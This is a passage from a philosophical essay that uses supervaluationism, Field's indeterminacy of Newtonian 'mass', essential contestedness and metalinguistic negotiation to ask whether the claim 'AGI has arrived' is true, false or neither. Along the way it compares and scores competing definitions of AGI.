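The subvaluationist verdict is less absurd than it sounds, because subvaluationists don't have to accept "AGI has arrived and it has not", which is true on no precisification. They do have to accept "AGI has arrived" and "AGI has not arrived" separately while rejecting the sentence that joins them, but supervaluationists have a similar problem, since they accept "AGI has arrived or it has not" without accepting either half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no more formal reason to prefer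 one theory than the other. It also cites experiments in which people were as ready to describe borderline cases as "both" as "neither".

The supervaluationist's best reply is that people retract a claim when they discover that the case is borderline. In the encyclopedia's example, a professor says that Martha is a woman, then learns that she is younger than she looks and so a borderline case of "woman". He withdraws the remark and says only that she might be one. If truth on one precisification were enough, he would have no more reason to do so than a writer has to retract a spelling after learning that another is also permissible.

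Subvaluationism would also make announcements of AGI too easy to defend. Adding a definition can make a sentence true for a subvaluationist, though it can't make one supertrue. A company could defend "AGI has arrived" as true by finding one lenient but admissible definition that its model met, without addressing any of the stricter ones.

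## Which definitions are admissible

"AGI has arrived" is neither true nor false under 30 of the 31 ways of choosing one or more of the five families of definitions. This count depends on each family containing admissible definitions, which are those consistent with what "AGI" already means. If every definition that Astra meets were inadmissible, "AGI has arrived" would be false.

### One meaning or several?

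A definition can sharpen "AGI" only if the word already has a meaning to sharpen. OpenAI's Charter and Chollet's definition may instead give it two separate meanings, as "bank" has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two tests for this kind of ambiguity. The first is whether a speaker can settle the matter by saying which sense was meant, and the result for "AGI" was mixed. The second is whether a speaker can stand by an assertion after learning that the word has another sense. Someone who says "All bachelors are men" can do so after learning that "bachelor" also means a male seal. But people withdraw a claim when they learn that the case is borderline, as the professor did with Martha.

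Suppose an engineer says that AGI has arrived because a model outperforms the median adult at most desk tasks, and a colleague points out that the model fails Chollet's definition. If she replies that she meant something else by "AGI", she is treating the definitions as separate meanings. Forrester and Halperin could both reply that way, because each had named a standard. But many people would retreat to "it has arguably arrived", and critics of an unqualified claim tend to reply that the system isn't really AGI. People don't respond to ambiguous words that way. A zoologist can call a young male seal without a mate a "bachelor", and nobody objects that it isn't really one. Ambiguous words also let a speaker switch senses within a sentence, as in "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank", whereas "We have AGI but we don't have AGI" sounds like a contradiction. So when people use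 "AGI" without naming a standard, they seem to treat it as one word with one unclear meaning.

Fine calls vagueness "ambiguity on a grand and systematic scale". In his example, the vague word "nice" has too little meaning to settle the case of 14. An ambiguous version has too much meaning, since one sense covers numbers above 15 and the other covers numbers above 14, so 15 is nice in only one sense. A vague word may have infinitely many precisifications, and penumbral connections may tie them together. Someone can learn one sense of an ambiguous word, such as "bank" for the side of a river, without suspecting that it has another, but anyone who understands a vague word such as "bald" already knows roughly how to make it precise.

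By that standard, "AGI" looks vague within each family of definitions and closer to ambiguous between families. Someone who understands the Charter won't be surprised that "most" could mean 51% or 70% of work, but they might never guess from it that a rival definition measures how efficiently a system learns new skills.

If the families are separate meanings, "AGI has arrived" might be supertrue without being true. David Lewis treated vague words as ambiguous among many precise concepts, and held that an ambiguous sentence is true when it is true in all its senses. According to the encyclopedia, Michael Tye objects that such a sentence would have been true if someone had disambiguated it, but that this doesn't make it true as it stands. On Tye's view, even if a machine met every definition, "AGI has arrived" would not be true without disambiguation. But a listener who believed it would not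 be misled, whichever sense the speaker had in mind.

### Newton's "mass"

Some words seem to be indeterminate without being vague. In *Vagueness as Indeterminacy*, Weatherson discusses the invented word "child*", which applies to everyone under 16 and to nobody aged 18 or over. Whether it applies to 16- and 17-year-olds is undecided, but the range of undecided cases has sharp boundaries. His other example, from Hartry Field's 1973 paper *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference*, is "mass" as Newtonian physicists used it.

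Relativity distinguishes two kinds of mass that Newton did not. An object's proper mass stays the same at any speed, while its relativistic mass grows with speed. Field argued that the word "mass", as Newton used it, "partially denoted" both, because nothing in his usage picked out one of them. Newtonians believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. They also believed that mass doesn't depend on speed, which is true only of proper mass. Field counts a sentence containing the word as true if it is true whichever quantity "mass" denotes, and false if it is false whichever one it denotes. Each of the two beliefs is then neither true nor false, but their conjunction is false, because no single quantity makes both true.

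Newtonians could overlook the difference between relativistic mass and proper mass because the two are almost equal at ordinary speeds. Relativistic mass is proper mass divided by √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *v* is the object's speed and *c* is the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light the two differ by about half a per cent, but at nine-tenths, relativistic mass is 2.3 times as large.

This example from physics may be the best model for "AGI". Toner points out that people could once ignore the differences between AGI definitions. The uneven progress of machines made those differences matter, just as high speeds make the differences between the physical quantities matter. However, each quantity in physics is precise, while each family of AGI definitions is itself vague.

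Weatherson doesn't accept that "child*" and "mass" belong in a separate category. He argues that vagueness and indeterminacy are the same thing, and that people who exclude "child*" often do so because it can't generate a sorites paradox, such as the one about removing grains from a heap one at a time. But "has few children" can't generate one either, and it is clearly vague. An academic with one child has few children and an academic with five does not, yet nobody feels compelled to agree that if two is few, so is three. If Weatherson is right, it doesn't matter for "AGI" whether the rival definitions differ by small degrees or are sharply distinct. Even if he is wrong, Field's rule for truth has the same form as the supervaluationist's.

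A more serious problem may come from Weatherson's point that competent speakers needn't know what makes a word apply. Two people can both understand "good" even if one thinks it depends on God's commands and the other thinks it depends on consequences. Similarly, the definitions of AGI could be rival theories about a single property, with at most one of them correct. Supervaluing over them would then be a mistake, just as it would be a mistake to supervalue over the values in a confidence interval.

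For that to be so, something would have to make one theory correct. The obvious candidate is a single underlying ability that explains performance across all mental tasks. Psychologists have proposed such a factor in humans, known as *g*, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. But *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews the objection that other causal structures could produce the same correlations. The case is weaker still for machines, since GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. There may still be a fact about what general intelligence is that would settle the dispute, but nobody has found it.

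### Clear cases

A definition that fits the existing meaning of "AGI" must meet two fairly firm constraints. It must classify the clear cases correctly, and it must not count a weaker system as AGI while excluding a stronger one.

A program that can do only one thing, however well, is clearly not AGI, and a machine that can do all the mental work people can do clearly is. The table shows whether each definition would misclassify a machine of either kind. It includes a test that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues attribute to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter an average American home and make coffee.

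| AGI means | Narrow machine that would qualify | General machine that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| passing a five-minute conversation test | a program that can only make small talk | one that won't pretend to be human |
| passing a two-hour test with expert judges | none obvious | one that won't pretend to be human |
| having earned $100 billion in profit | a share-trading program | one that its owner gives away |
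| already doing most economically valuable work | none obvious | one that employers haven't adopted |
| making coffee in a stranger's home | a robot built only for that | one without a body |
| matching people on ARC-AGI-3 | a program that learns only grid games | none obvious |
| learning any skill as efficiently as people do | none obvious | none obvious |

A system could pass the five-minute test, the profit test or the coffee test without being AGI, and an AGI could fail any of them. These tests may still provide evidence of intelligence, but none of them defines "AGI". The longer conversation test does better, and its defenders could also count a machine as AGI if it *could* pass, whether or not it is willing to lie.

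Definitions that require a body are harder to judge. A completely paralysed physicist still has general intelligence, which suggests that the concept doesn't include the ability to move things. Someone who thinks intelligence depends on a body can reply that the physicist has spent years perceiving the world, and perhaps acting in it. But that is a claim about how intelligence develops. It would be false if a machine acquired the same mental abilities in some other way, so it would be odd to make it true by definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar point about definitions that require humanlike processes. They argue that whether a machine needs such processes to match human results is an empirical question, which a definition shouldn't settle. But they also criticise Morris and colleagues for leaving out physical tasks without explanation, since these are no harder to test than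 mental ones.

The rule about stronger systems excludes a few more readings. A conversation test breaks the rule if knowing more makes a machine do worse, and the Charter breaks it if "most" is measured by current wages. Both definitions are easy to repair, because the machine can hide what it knows and "most" can be measured by wages from an earlier year.

The Charter's definition is admissible if it concerns what a system could do. The definitions by breadth, Ngo's longer time limits and Chollet's definition are also admissible. The short conversation tests are not, although they gave the surest "yes". Without them, the case for calling "AGI has arrived" neither true nor false depends on the lenient readings of "most" and on Chen and colleagues' expert tier.

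### Would a copy of an ordinary person count?

An artificial copy of an ordinary adult's mind, with the same memory, common sense and ability to learn, would seem to have general intelligence, since the original has it. But the copy could not outperform professionals in most occupations, score 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale or win a medal at a mathematics olympiad. If the copy is a clear case of AGI, then the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, the 100-point standard and 1-year AGI are inadmissible, because each excludes it. Chen and colleagues' expert tier would also be too strict as a requirement, but they offer it as evidence of general intelligence, which people can have without reaching that tier.

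Many people would deny that the copy is a clear case. On their understanding, AGI is a machine that can do what the whole skilled workforce can do, and one ordinary person can't do that. This seems to be a real ambiguity, and it runs through several of the families. It also affects the result:

- If AGI has to match one person, Astra's breadth makes "yes" plausible, while its doubtful memory and slower learning make "no" plausible. The sentence stays in the gap.
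- If AGI has to match the workforce, most of the evidence points to "no". Only a lenient reading of "most", such as a bare majority of mental tasks, could still make the sentence true.

Someone who asks whether AGI has arrived could therefore get a more useful answer by first saying which of these they mean.

### Early usage and present purposes

One might try to settle which definitions are admissible by asking what the term's first users meant. The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. In the early 2000s Shane Legg suggested the term to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who made it the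 title of a book. They wanted a name for machines unlike the narrow programs most of the field was building.

Gubrud's description includes learning, breadth and useful work, so it gives some support to three of the families, but it doesn't mention passing for human. It also requires the speed and complexity of a brain. None of the later definitions does, and nobody thinks this makes them all inadmissible. *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders* (Collins, 2018) gives "smartphone" as an example of a word whose meaning has changed. It once covered any phone that could send emails and play Tetris, and now requires much more. Early usage can show that a definition has a precedent, but it can't override the term's current meaning.

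Present usage isn't a simple guide either, because it isn't clear whose usage counts. Collins, following the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, points out that a community of speakers has no precise boundary. Investors, AI researchers and newspaper readers all use "AGI", and a definition may fit one group's usage but not another's.

Speakers may also have good reasons to depart from usage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people judge a way of making a word precise by its simplicity and fruitfulness as well as by how much existing usage it preserves, and the best balance sometimes requires reclassifying a clear case. Astronomers did this in 2006 when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. By Fine's standard, such a definition changes the word's meaning. Showing that a definition of AGI is useful may justify recommending it, but it doesn't show that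 the definition is admissible in the supervaluationist's sense.

### Does the choice depend on values?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that technical considerations alone can't settle the definition of AGI. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. When we call someone healthy, for example, we describe their body and also judge that it is in a good state, so people who value different things may disagree about who is healthy. The concept of AGI is thick too because it includes intelligence, and it also raises the question of which machines are worth building.

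The Charter's definition gives less weight to work that isn't "economically valuable". Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, goes further with a test in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. Morris and colleagues count artistic and social tasks, which are harder to measure, because people value them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider such choices errors, but they object to presenting them as purely technical and want a wider public to help make them.

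The philosopher W. B. Gallie described concepts of this kind as "essentially contested". Competent speakers keep disagreeing about how to apply them, because these concepts combine description with praise and evidence can't settle how to weigh their parts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 preprint by the management researcher J. E. Aguilera Briones, notes that "intelligence" has several of the features Gallie listed. It is a term of praise, it has many components, new cases can change it, and its rival users know that others dispute it. Gallie also required the parties to recognise a shared example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether "intelligence" meets that condition.

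These arguments are a good explanation of why the dispute persists, but they don't make all definitions equally good. People disagree about what health is, but everyone agrees that a man dying of pneumonia isn't healthy. Similarly, differences in values may explain why only some people count unpaid care as work, but they can't make a share-trading program generally intelligent. Some choices also don't depend on values. For example, we can test whether an ordinary adult would score 85 or 95 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

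### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes a way to compare definitions without declaring one of them true. He asks how well each would work as a public standard, so that independent people could agree on whether a system has met it. His five criteria are:

- **Testability:** whether the definition can become a test that a system could clearly pass or fail.
- **Generality:** whether it requires breadth across different fields, fixed before anyone sees how a system performs.
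- **Autonomy:** whether it states if a system must set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts. Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- **Comparison:** whether it says which humans, or what other standard, a system must match.
- **Stability:** whether the same rule gives comparable results over time.

He rates each as high, partial or low and refuses to add up the ratings. His families partly overlap with the five used here.

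| Definition by | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Had AGI arrived, on 2024–2025 evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| performance on many tasks | partial | low | low | low | low | yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| economic value | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | undetermined |
| levels of ability | partial | high | high | partial | partial | no |
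| a profile of mental abilities | high | high | partial | high | partial | no |
| efficiency of learning | high | high | partial | high | partial | no |

A sixth position, that AGI has no useful definition, gets a low mark for testability and refuses to answer yes or no.

The last column rests on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones attributes much of the claim's appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult". The claim relies on task-by-task comparisons with such adults, while Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase for a standard that covers the whole range of mental abilities. A listener may think that a system has met the stricter standard when it has met only the looser one.

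Alongside the marks, an audit of who controls each definition records who wrote it, who would profit from a "yes", who certifies that a system qualifies, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. OpenAI wrote the Charter's definition and may revise it internally without disclosing how. ARC Prize publishes its tests in numbered versions and discloses its prizes, but it too controls the tasks. A company's financial interest gives outsiders a reason to want someone else to certify the result, though it doesn't make the company's definition wrong.

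If the marks decided which definitions are admissible, the answer would depend on the pass mark, even with no change in the machines. If all five families are kept, the claim of arrival is in the gap as long as it is true under the performance family. Excluding every family with a low mark removes the performance family, the only one under which the claim is true. The claim is then superfalse if it is false under the economic family, and remains in the gap otherwise. Excluding every family without at least one high mark removes the economic family too, which makes the claim superfalse.

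Aguilera Briones doesn't use his marks this way, and they are too weak to support it. He chose the definitions, grouped them, wrote the criteria and gave the marks himself, and no independent scorer has repeated the exercise. He got the same split with a different grouping, but admits that checking his own work is not an independent trial. Some of the evidence is also out of date. The "no" for learning relied on a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, but Opus 5 has since scored 90.4% on that benchmark.

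The marks also depend on what the definition is for. A definition used to warn the public early may reasonably give false alarms, which would be unacceptable in one used to decide who owns what under a contract. Forecasters need a definition they can connect to measurable trends. Aguilera Briones expects people with these other purposes to weigh the criteria differently.

### Arguing about the word

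Two people who agree on what Astra can do but still argue over whether it is AGI may be arguing about how to use the word. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call such arguments metalinguistic negotiations in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013). For example, two sports commentators might agree on how fast the racehorse Secretariat ran and how hard he trained but disagree about whether he was an athlete. Each may be speaking truly in his own sense of "athlete". Their disagreement is still real because each is recommending his own use of the word, and how people use it affects whom they honour.

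"AGI" is well suited to such negotiations because commercial rights once depended on the term under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and it still carries prestige. Someone who says that AGI has arrived may be urging others to treat current machines as what everyone was waiting for, perhaps because they want governments to act now. Someone who denies it may be urging them to keep the word for something more capable, perhaps because they want investors to be more careful.

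Supervaluationism can show that "AGI has arrived" is neither true nor false given what "AGI" means. But if speakers are disputing what "AGI" ought to mean, that result doesn't settle their dispute. There can still be good reasons for or against a particular use of the word, such as the risk of misleading people about their jobs.

Speakers would often deny that they were arguing about a word and insist that they were talking about machines. A defender of the theory can answer that people don't always notice when they are arguing about a word, but this doesn't explain every case. Mike Knoop responded to Astra by saying that the evidence wasn't there yet, which makes little sense as a proposal about usage. A single argument over AGI can contain both a disagreement about the word and a disagreement about the machines. One way to separate them is to ask what further test result would change each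 speaker's mind. If no result would, they are probably negotiating over how to use the word.

### When people disagree about the set

So far we have assumed a single set of admissible definitions, but there could be several acceptable sets, perhaps because people with different values would each draw up their own. Under a cautious rule, a sentence is true only if it is true on every definition in every acceptable set, and false only if it is false on every one. This is equivalent to pooling all the sets into one and supervaluing over it.

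The toy definitions based on jobs, tests and games show the effect. One group accepts the jobs and tests definitions, and another accepts jobs and games. A system can meet any combination of the three, which gives eight possibilities.

| The system meets | "This is AGI" on jobs and tests | On jobs and games | On the pooled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | superfalse | superfalse | superfalse |
| jobs | gap | gap | gap |
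| tests | gap | superfalse | gap |
| games | superfalse | gap | gap |
| jobs and tests | supertrue | gap | gap |
| jobs and games | gap | supertrue | gap |
| tests and games | gap | gap | gap |
| all three | supertrue | supertrue | supertrue |

Each group has four kinds of system in the gap, but the pooled set has six. With *n* independent definitions, all but two of the 2ⁿ combinations are in the gap, or 14 out of 16 for four definitions and 30 out of 32 for five. Real definitions overlap, so some combinations never occur. For example, no system could be a 1-year AGI without being a 1-hour AGI, as long as the tasks stay the same.

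The cautious rule also loses information. Both groups agree that a system that meets only the jobs definition is borderline. They disagree about one that meets both jobs and tests, which the first group counts as AGI and the second counts as borderline. The pooled set makes both systems borderline. Fine avoids this by using sets of precisifications, sets of those sets, and so on, to distinguish a clear borderline case from a borderline case of a borderline case. He admits that we seem to have no intuitions beyond two or three such levels.

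### "Admissible" is vague too

Even a single group may be unable to say exactly which definitions it accepts. Collins asks whether a man who is five feet tall is definitely short. He is, unless one could reasonably sharpen "short" to exclude men taller than 4 feet 11 inches, and it isn't clear whether one could. The same problem arises for "most cognitive tasks". A threshold of 60% is surely an admissible reading of "most", and 100% is not because it would mean "all", but the meaning of the word doesn't determine the highest admissible threshold. Suppose a future system can do 96% of the tasks and meets every other definition. It is definitely AGI if the highest admissible threshold is 95%, but borderline if the highest is 97%.

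Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of the view that vague words have hidden sharp boundaries, considers this a serious problem for supervaluationism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, he argues that if "definitely" is vague, supertruth lacks properties that truth normally has, so truth can't be supertruth. One such property is that if a sentence is true, it is also true that it is true. Suppose "This is AGI", said of the system that can do 96% of the tasks, is true on every admissible definition, but it is unclear whether a stricter definition, on which it is false, is admissible too. Then the sentence is supertrue, but the claim that it is supertrue is not.

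Rosanna Keefe replies in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000) that supervaluationists can simply accept that "admissible" is vague. On their theory, a sentence is true if it is true on all admissible precisifications. If it is sometimes unclear which precisifications are admissible, then it is sometimes unclear whether a sentence is true, as one would expect in a vague language. Collins objects that the theory fails to explain vagueness without an account of what makes a precisification admissible. This seems to ask too much, since one can explain what a forest fire is without saying how many trees make a forest. Keefe's reply is less help to someone who must decide whether the system is AGI, since they learn from it only that there may be no answer.

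The philosopher Nicholas Smith offers a way to keep the method while giving up the claim that Williamson attacks. On his account, plurivaluationism, a vague word has many acceptable interpretations and there is no further property of supertruth. People may still call a sentence "simply true" when it is true on all the acceptable interpretations, but this is only a convenient way of talking. Someone who accepted this account could still use every table in the previous sections. But "acceptable" would still be vague, and the practical problem of borderline cases would remain.

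### Too many definitions or too few

A supervaluationist who admits too many definitions will never get an answer. Suppose one definition counts any machine that can do arithmetic, and another requires a machine to be better than every human at everything, including being a particular child's mother. Since every calculator meets the first and no machine could ever meet the second, "AGI has arrived" was neither true nor false in 1970 and would stay that way forever. Collins makes the same point about "short", which would become meaningless if we allowed every possible sharpening, including one that covers only men under three feet tall.

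Admitting too few definitions has the opposite effect. If only one perfectly precise definition is admissible, there are no truth-value gaps, and "AGI has arrived" is either true or false. But this tells us only whether a machine meets that definition, which we could have found out without using the word "AGI". A company could also get the answer it wants by choosing the definition, and so could a sceptic by recognising only the strictest one.

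No formula picks out the right set between these extremes, but people can choose one without assuming the answer. One safeguard is to exclude a definition only for a reason that would still apply if the definition gave the opposite verdict. For example, people can exclude a definition because it would count a program that can only make small talk, but not because it would mean that we already have AGI, unless it is independently clear that we don't. Another safeguard is to fix the set before the next model comes out. Aguilera Briones includes this in his criterion of stability, which lets people revise a standard for future systems but not after seeing the results.

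### New names, an official standard or no word at all

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. If the engineer and her colleague stop saying "AGI", they may find they agree that the model beats the median adult at most desk tasks but learns new skills less efficiently than people do. In that case, their dispute was only about the word. If they need a short name for each property, they can add subscripts and say that the model is AGI₁ but not AGI₂. Physicists did something similar when they replaced Newton's "mass" with two terms. Ngo's t-AGI and Morris and colleagues' levels already work this way.

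Subscripts help people who want to describe machines accurately. They don't make any of the definitions precise, because "most" is as vague in the definition of AGI₁ as it was before. They also won't settle who may use the unmodified word, because journalists and investors respond to "AGI" rather than "AGI₁".

An official standard would be more useful where something, such as a law or a contract, depends on a yes or no. Astronomers could redefine "planet" because they had an international union that most of them recognised. AI has no such body, and its largest companies would all have an interest in the result. Aguilera Briones wants countries to be able to contest and revise the definitions they import from foreign companies, but he warns that giving this task to an unaccountable ministry at home would only change who controls the answer. An official standard would also share the weakness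 Ng sees in fixed tests, which is a reason to keep some of its tests secret and to revise them on a published schedule.

The remaining option is to stop using the word. This would barely affect much of the work on AI, because a safety researcher can study whether a model deceives its users without deciding whether it is AGI. A law can likewise refer to systems that can carry out a cyberattack without help, which is easier to check and closer to the law's purpose. But people would lose a familiar name for a goal that many researchers have shared since before any machine came close to it. They would probably also find a replacement, such as "superintelligence", which is already popular. Anyone who adopts that word will have to explain which humans a machine must surpass, and at how many tasks.
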